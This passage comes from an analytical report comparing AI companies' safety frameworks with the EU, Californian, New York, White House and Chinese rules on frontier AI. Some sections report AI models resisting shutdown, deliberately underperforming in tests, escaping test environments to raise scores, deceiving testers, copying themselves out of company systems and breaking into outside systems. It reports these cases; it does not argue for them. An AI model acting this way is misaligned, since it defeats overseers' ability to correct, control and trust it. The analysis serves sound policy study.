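SaferAI's median overall score is 18%. Frameworks that cover more topics tend to score higher. The six with all nine elements in METR's table average 25%, and the other six average 13%. But scores in the first group range from 18% to 34%, so companies that look identical in METR's table can have SaferAI scores that differ by almost a factor of two.

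A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is central to the if-then rule, but it counts for only 3.25% of the overall score (20% of a group of criteria that makes up 65% of one quarter of the score). The overall score is therefore a better guide to how thoroughly a company describes its risk management than to whether it would halt development.

### The 54% ceiling

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the highest-scoring promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. With the usual weights, this "peer ceiling" is 54%.

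SaferAI's oversight score, for example, gives equal weight to two criteria: whether a company has a board committee that oversees risk decisions, and whether it has another governing body outside the board. OpenAI and Naver get 90% for the committee and 0% for the outside body, so each averages 45%. Anthropic gets 25% for the committee and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so it averages 50%. A company that combined the best score on each criterion would average 82.5%, but no real company exceeds 50%.

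The ceiling is three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting promises that others have already made. It is also 20 points above the best framework's score, because the companies are strong in different areas. This is evidence against substantive convergence, since if all twelve frameworks made the same promises, they would all have the same score and the ceiling would equal it.

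The true ceiling is probably a bit lower, because the highest of twelve scores is more likely than the others to be one that reviewers set too generously, and the calculation uses that score 65 times. SaferAI also cautions that a practice that works for one company may not suit another. Companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the frontier leaders hold the top score on 16 criteria, possibly because a promise is easier to publish when the company is unlikely to have to act on it.

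### Why one set of scores cannot show convergence

The twelve overall scores have a mean of about 19% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as Simmons and colleagues do, gives 0.41. This ratio measures how much the frameworks' scores varied at one time. Detecting sigma convergence, a shrinking spread, requires scoring frameworks the same way at two dates.

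No earlier scores are comparable. SaferAI published ratings in October 2024, but they covered everything a company had made public, including research papers, while the later study covered only the frameworks. The set of companies also changed. Only three frameworks existed when the Seoul summit opened, so a comparison between then and 2025 would mostly reflect the nine new ones.

Even with two good sets of scores, whether the frameworks appear to converge could depend on the measure. If every company gained ten percentage points, the standard deviation would stay at about 8, suggesting no convergence. But the mean would rise to 29%, so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean would fall from 0.41 to 0.27, suggesting a lot of convergence.

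Zhu recommends that researchers state which version they scored and score again after each revision. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4, and by October Meta had renamed its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Many of the revisions that Zhu traced weakened commitments, but that alone does not show whether the companies' policies became more alike.

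### Equal scores for different promises

A SaferAI score is in effect a distance from an ideal framework, which makes it closer to a measure of delta convergence. Two towns can both be 100 miles from London and still be 200 miles from each other. xAI and Nvidia both score 16% overall:

| Criterion | xAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Defines its security measures precisely | 0% | 50% |
| Describes in words how much risk it will accept | 50% | 10% |
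| Designates people who can challenge management | 0% | 50% |
| Encourages and protects staff who raise concerns | 75% | 10% |
| Has a policy of halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 25% |

Frameworks can differ even when they get the same score on the same criterion. Four companies share the top score of 50% on halting development. OpenAI promises to halt further development when a model reaches a critical threshold. Anthropic, in the version that SaferAI scored, promised to pause training of more capable models. Meta would stop only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so the rule might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable.

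METR and SaferAI also disagree about which companies have promised to halt development if necessary. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting, but SaferAI gives it 10% on this commitment. METR does not count xAI, which SaferAI ranks among the top four. Both groups know these documents well, so their disagreement suggests that the wording is unclear.

The underlying rules can differ widely, as they do for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of three companies. METR's table lists cyber operations among Anthropic's topics, but Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that the threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0. OpenAI's "high" threshold applies when a model can, for instance, automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended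 target. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI and DeepMind have roughly the same harm in mind, but OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while DeepMind's depends on the damage that would follow. To translate between the two, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm per year as the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. To use invented numbers, 1,000 attacks a year with a 1% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success would cost $100 million a year. If a public model doubled the number of attacks and raised the success rate to 1.5%, it would add $200 million, bringing the total to $300 million. If restricting the model to vetted customers cut the added harm by four-fifths, it would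 add only $40 million. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so it could cross OpenAI's threshold both times but DeepMind's only when it is public.

Anterola and colleagues found more common ground on automated AI research. They could write a single minimum threshold, based on the speed of AI progress, that covered the language of all three companies. This is one of the better signs of convergence in substance, though companies that share a minimum can still have different triggers. One of OpenAI's triggers requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, while DeepMind's refers to substantial acceleration and gives no number. For biological weapons, they concluded that public evidence was too limited to support any common minimum.

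### What all the frameworks leave out

All twelve companies score 0% on three of SaferAI's criteria. None of them states the risk it will accept as a number that combines probability and severity, justifies departing from the levels of risk that other industries accept, or promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. These shared omissions are a kind of agreement, but because SaferAI took its criteria from other industries, they may only show that AI companies have not yet adopted those industries' practices.

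Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, identifies another omission, which is that frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's systems but fail to improve itself further. The developer's framework might require it to tighten security, but would not specify what cloud providers should do or who would coordinate them. Nuclear safety has a standard international scale for classifying incidents, and international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

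Mengesha argues that companies neglect this preparation because it costs each of them money while the benefits go to everyone. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which each organisation would record in advance what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

The argument is persuasive about joint planning, but frameworks do make some provision for emergencies. SaferAI gives Nvidia 75% for its incident procedures, which include regular safety drills, and gives Anthropic and G42 90% for promising to share information with governments and other companies. The frameworks lack an agreed plan for what the recipients would do with that information.

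### Grok 4 and the evidence on practice

In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports how it tested a model and what it found. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. This case of policy–practice decoupling is unusually easy to see, because anybody could check whether xAI had published the card. xAI might have replied that its framework was still the draft it had published for the Seoul deadline.

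The case also shows that a score for written promises is weak evidence of behaviour. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for telling the public about its risks, based on a later version of its framework, and no company scored higher.

There is little broader evidence on what companies do in practice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover weight security, so practice may lag behind the published texts on this topic. But the study concerned older commitments, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security.

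### The case for discretion

SaferAI's method underrates careful companies that write little, and SaferAI acknowledges that it may also overrate a company that makes detailed promises and ignores them. It scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a threshold set far too high could still earn full marks. Reasonable people may also disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. One such disagreement would change an overall score only slightly, but Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart, so a few could reverse their order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' research and model cards, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

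A more basic objection is that low scores may be appropriate. AI developers are writing rules for abilities that do not exist yet, without the decades of accidents that aviation could learn from. Detailed promises also expose a company to lawsuits, and the Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. But it objects that outsiders cannot use such a framework to hold the company to account, and that companies may all lower their standards together if they measure their risks against one another's.

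The field's youth seems to excuse low scores in risk analysis more than in governance. In risk analysis, where companies may need methods that nobody has invented, the peer ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, yet eight of the twelve frameworks score 0% for an executive risk officer and seven score 0% for internal audit. Company discretion is easy to defend in choosing how to test for a danger that nobody has seen, but much harder to defend in deciding who checks the test or whether to publish the result.

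## July 2025 to December 2026: European and American rules require frameworks

Until mid-2025, no law penalized a developer for lacking a safety framework or ignoring its own. The European Commission published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. California's governor signed a law on frameworks that September, and New York's governor signed another in December.

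### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Legislators left out the details because the technology was so new, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's code of practice supplies those details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

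The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller ones. A signatory must have a framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission about such a model, and must give it to the AI Office. The framework has to cover at least four risks:

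- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes it easier to attack people with such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

DeepSeek later used this list too. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

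For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for going ahead.

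Tarn Systems, the invented company with the vague framework, would have to make the same two changes as for the Seoul commitments. But it would still decide how much risk was acceptable, because the code sets no limit.

Outside evaluation was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Companies objected that the Act did not require it, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". According to CSIS, the final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

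Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks accepted the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

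### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, responds to incidents, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before release, for instance by evading its developer's controls.

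The law leaves most of a framework's substance to the company. It does not set thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses the company's own. But the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework, fails to publish required documents, fails to report an incident, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

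Larkfield, the invented company with the precise framework, promises not to release a model whose biological filter has failed. SB 53 would make it illegal to break that promise. Tarn could release the same model without clearly breaking its framework, which says only that management "may consider" a delay. The law therefore creates more legal risk for Larkfield, even though it made the better promise.

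In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by any such model. OpenAI replied that it had meant this requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

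SB 53 is stronger on changes to a framework. A company can still weaken its promises, but if it materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

It is unclear which developers California's law will cover. Its framework duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. South Korea's law uses the same computing threshold. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models had passed this level by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen others were between the European and Californian thresholds. These are outside estimates, because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use, but they suggest that a developer at the frontier could still fall outside the law.

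### New York and the states that followed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) began as a more demanding bill. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier version also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Later changes removed all three provisions and brought the law close to SB 53. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

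New York also adopted California's criteria for which developers to cover. Probably because of DeepSeek's R1, it had considered a lower spending threshold for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. CSIS points out that this threshold would have missed small, dangerous models made in other ways. The final law also lowered the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and added loss of control to the risks it covers, as SB 53 had done. The two laws converged in substance, since they now require similar actions from the same companies, but much of this happened because New York gave up stricter rules.

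Illinois, by contrast, had approved a bill by June 2026, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require it, but was not close to passing. Massachusetts' S. 2630 largely follows California and requires companies only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

None of these bills revived the boldest parts of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power to check their customers.

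### The federal government tries to stop the states

The Trump administration has tried to prevent states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict funding to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch federal law that would override, or pre-empt, state laws.

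The administration became more worried about the models themselves in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered requiring a government review before release, but the executive order it issued in June made early government access voluntary. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access in their release schedules.

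Congress was still deadlocked at the end of September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The state laws therefore remained in force, although a future federal law could override them.

### What came from the companies

The table compares the legal requirements with the twelve company frameworks that METR and SaferAI assessed in 2025.

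| Provision | Company frameworks | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | In nine of twelve | Measurable tiers for four named risks | Describe how the company sets them |
| Holding back a model | Nine of twelve set conditions | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Keep any promise made in the framework |
| Security of model weights | In eleven of twelve | Required | Describe the company's practices |
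| Outside evaluation | Some provide for it | Required, with two exceptions | Disclose any use of it |
| Reporting incidents to government | A few promise to share information | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. New York: 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | In some | Included | California only |
| Fines | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

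The first three provisions (thresholds, the conditions attached to them and the protection of weights) came from the companies and their advisers, and were all in the policies of 2023. The reporting deadlines resemble those for data breaches and other cybersecurity incidents. Fines and duties to report to a regulator are ordinary tools of government that no company would have imposed on itself.

Companies also tried to shape the laws. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules covering only the largest developers, for state, federal or international legislators to adopt. The proposal resembles SB 53, but the California bill was already under discussion, so each may have influenced the other.

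CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on several texts at once, and rejects the idea that the EU simply exported its model. Bengio, for example, publicly supported SB 1047 before he helped draft the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the expert report that California commissioned after the veto. This account fits the evidence on shared professionals, but the overlap makes it hard to tell who influenced whom.

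CSIS concludes that the rules converge on how to govern a model but differ on which models and risks to cover. The convergence on governance is only partial. The European and Californian texts both cover risk mitigation, but only the European one directs a company not to proceed when mitigation fails.

### Companies revise their documents for the law

The laws were inspired by company documents, and companies soon changed those documents in response. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The new framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

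Within months of the separation, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped cyber operations, but the compliance framework still covered cyberattacks, so the law seems to have preserved a commitment on that subject. But a company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements only partly limits this, because a company that honestly announces a weaker voluntary policy has not misled anyone.

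xAI dated a new version of its framework 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, and gave it almost the same name that the law uses for such documents. Its previous version had come out less than three weeks after the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August. One such coincidence would mean little, but two suggest that xAI was writing for legal deadlines. This is what coercion predicts.

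Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU code listed it as a systemic risk. DeepMind had also done its own research on manipulation, so it might have added the category anyway. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework but later signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. OpenAI's public framework need not cover the same risks as the one it gives to the AI Office, so comparing only public texts could now understate how similar companies' obligations are.

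### The White House accord

While Europe and several US states had made frameworks a legal duty, the US federal government returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short agreement at the White House. All six companies already had frameworks. Trump published the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In the first title, "super intelligence" means AI in general, which Trump prefers to call by that name, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

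The agreement followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems. It calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

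The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but it creates no legal duties and has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the AI industry pledge. Semafor's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) traces the idea to a conversation, which The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) says was with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They had sat together at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and some officials helped shape the text. Meta had refused to sign the EU code, so it was evidently more comfortable with unenforceable commitments that it had helped write.

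Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies have published a safety framework and signed the EU code, so the missing signatures don't show that they reject safety frameworks.

Reactions varied even among people who welcomed the accord. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued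 that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The accord is thin as a safety framework, since it does not require capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, or publication of test results. But it is stronger than most company frameworks on oversight. It calls for internal checks that many of them lack, and for the outside audits that industry opposition had helped to remove from New York's law.

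### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed on some deadlines.

The table lists each layer of the accord with the dates given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

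| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside checks | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee | 31 January 2027 |

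These promises to hire an auditor by the end of the year are easy to check, but they are much less informative about safety. Stan notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit had taken place.

The auditors will also need standards to audit against. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, which could supply common tests and definitions. Its standards might gain some legal weight, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practices into their frameworks. The three companies would then help set the standards for themselves and their competitors. But shared tests would also make it much easier to compare companies' results, which the differences between their thresholds now prevent.

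### Whether the law adds substance

The best evidence that law adds substance is that it imposes duties companies had mostly not accepted voluntarily. Developers must now report serious incidents by a deadline, and in California they must also explain changes to their frameworks and address the risks of models they use internally. The EU code goes further by requiring a company to hold back a model if the company considers its risk unacceptable.

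CSIS warns, however, that the most widely accepted measures are the "minimum common denominator" that everyone involved could agree to. The American bills support this. Legislators proposed shutdown requirements, audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but the versions that became law in California and New York contained none of them. The Illinois law does include audits, so the minimum can rise.

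Penalties for breaking one's own framework also give companies a reason to promise less. The fine probably matters less than the publicity and the investigation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's AI Act. A company that fears a lawsuit can change "we will pause" to "we may pause", publish its reasons within 30 days, and comply with the law from then on.

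Europe has a partial remedy, because its AI Office can examine whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company followed it. The Commission only gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so companies have had little time to learn how strictly it will interpret their commitments.

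## 2024 to 2026: government guidance outside the United States and the European Union

The European and American rules start from a document that the developer writes. Other governments could draw on the same company frameworks and summit texts, but most relied on voluntary guidance. South Korea, with its AI Basic Act, was an exception. Five ideas from the company frameworks help show how much these governments borrowed: capability thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting development or release, published company policies, and loss of control.

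### Three versions of China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed of these documents. Despite its name, it is government guidance for the whole AI industry, not a single developer's policy. Its publisher, the standards committee TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, 2024), version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (Lin, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025), and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

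| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle on preventing loss of control | Adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| Misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons; developers should keep weapons data out of training | Adds that extremists and terrorists could get weapons knowledge through AI | Adds a section on AI and cyberattacks |
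| Risk grading | By features, functions and uses | By intelligence, use and scale | The same three factors |
| Agents | Little attention | Little attention | Four kinds of risk, and an appendix |

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework already included an extreme loss-of-control scenario. It did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). To address this, version 2.0 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", in the official English quoted in Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

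TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last case closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. The preface also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could exceed people's ability to predict and control it.

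"Loss of control" has come to mean several things in Chinese guidance. Version 2.0 also uses the phrase for the risk that terrorists obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and listed "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That could cover an agent that deletes the wrong files. A search for the phrase would return all of these uses without distinguishing them.

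On weapons, version 1.0 identified the same risk as the Western frameworks, that AI would lower the skill a non-expert needs. Both it and version 2.0 also called on developers to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. This is sensible for a country whose developers often release open weights, because filters on users' requests cannot protect those models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that filtering training data can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than some other methods, though developers can hardly be sure of removing everything. For open models more generally, version 2.0 offers only a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying".

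### Grading uses instead of abilities

In version 1.0, TC260 suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, but it did not give a number or call for a halt at that threshold. Version 2.0 grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how many people use it, and TC260 kept these factors in version 3.0.

This grading can give different results from a capability threshold. Suppose a laboratory gives ten of its researchers a model that can design a new pathogen, while a bank uses a mediocre chatbot to serve 50 million customers. Larkfield, the invented company with the precise framework, would stop the first model and ignore the second. Under the Chinese factors, the laboratory's model would rate high for intelligence and low for scale, while the chatbot would rate low for intelligence and high for scale. A regulator could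 rate either one as riskier, depending on how it combined the factors.

The three factors suit a government that regulates banks, hospitals and power stations as well as AI developers. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 wants each sector's regulator to adapt the grading to its own field. But a system based on use can easily miss a dangerous model that has hardly any users yet, which is the case the company frameworks were written for.

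Agents are the main addition in version 3.0. TC260 distinguishes the risks that come from an agent's identity and permissions, its planning, the tools it calls and its memory. A 14-page appendix in the English edition sets out an "Agentic AI risk management framework". An agent with too many permissions is a practical problem for almost any company, even one whose model is not at the frontier.

### Does China ask developers for their own frameworks?

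None of the three versions seems to include a request for developers to publish their own frameworks. The omission is notable because AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector, so companies were the intended readers.

Version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for safety, according to a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, and improve their internal rules and emergency procedures. An expert quoted in the report describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. A developer could do all of this without telling the public which test result would make it hold back a model.

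The circuit breakers also differ from the halting conditions in company frameworks, which stop a developer from training or releasing a system, because they stop a system that is already running and misbehaving. The two could complement each other, but a circuit breaker cannot stop a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers.

In China the state expects to set the limits itself, and the framework is an early step towards that. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. TC260 moves quickly from guidance to standards. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, it published a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard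 on risk grading.

Those standards may still include more of the missing ideas. In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose own framework of July 2025 did include red lines and a halt. At the group's first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results. But the priorities TC260 published days later were mostly about applications, agents and data.

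Plans to test for dangerous capabilities have gone further than the testing itself. In February 2026 CAICT, the state think tank that drafted China's industry pledge, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI points out that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and that its published results in 2025 had narrowed to hallucinations and the security of coding models.

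### Foreign scenarios and domestic remedies

The wording suggests two sources for the Chinese concept of loss of control. In 2023 METR, under its earlier name, was testing whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves, and TC260 may have taken this scenario from that work or from the wider English-language literature. The remedy comes from older Chinese guidance. In September 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first company framework, a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and required AI to remain under human control.

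President Xi Jinping repeated the demand in July 2026, when he said that AI should "always remain under human control". Version 3.0 uses the same phrase. Domestic politics therefore explains much of the idea's prominence, regardless of what the document's drafters had read.

In the preface to a December 2024 report on AI risk, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) wrote that it had drawn widely on international initiatives, other economies' efforts and industry practice. This is direct evidence of borrowing but weaker evidence of learning in the strict sense, because nobody had yet shown which foreign practices worked.

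TC260's additions reflect local aims more clearly. In version 3.0, it lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, in the same chapter as data poisoning and models that deceive their testers. It also criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models as opaque and hard for outsiders to audit, though it acknowledges that users can remove such mechanisms from open models. Bureaucratic interest may also help explain the yearly updates. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through them.

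Extreme scenarios are a secondary concern in Chinese policy. Concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules far more. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework is aimed mostly at Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

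### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's guidance uses the word "capability" differently from company frameworks. In December 2025 its government technology agency, GovTech, published a version of a framework for agents built on a taxonomy of capabilities. This version has 46 risks and 108 controls, according to LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. A capability here is something an organisation lets an agent do, such as run code or send messages, and each one brings its own risks and controls. In a company framework, a dangerous capability is something the developer discovers in a model. GovTech's version can help a ministry decide whether an agent should have access to its email, but it sets no level of ability at which a developer must stop.

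Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which reached version 1.5 in June 2026, addresses organisations that deploy agents, according to LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Singapore treats frontier risks mainly as a matter for research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international scientific exchange that the country hosts, sets a research agenda that includes a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. It imposes no requirements on companies.

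Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. It lists ten perspectives for evaluation, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness. Another is high-risk and unintended use, but the guide has no capability thresholds or rule for halting. Japan's April 2024 guidelines for business refer developers of advanced systems to a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. Japan's AI law of May 2025 sets no penalties for developers. Ideas about severe risk therefore reached Japanese companies mostly through the G7.

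### Britain, India, Canada and Australia

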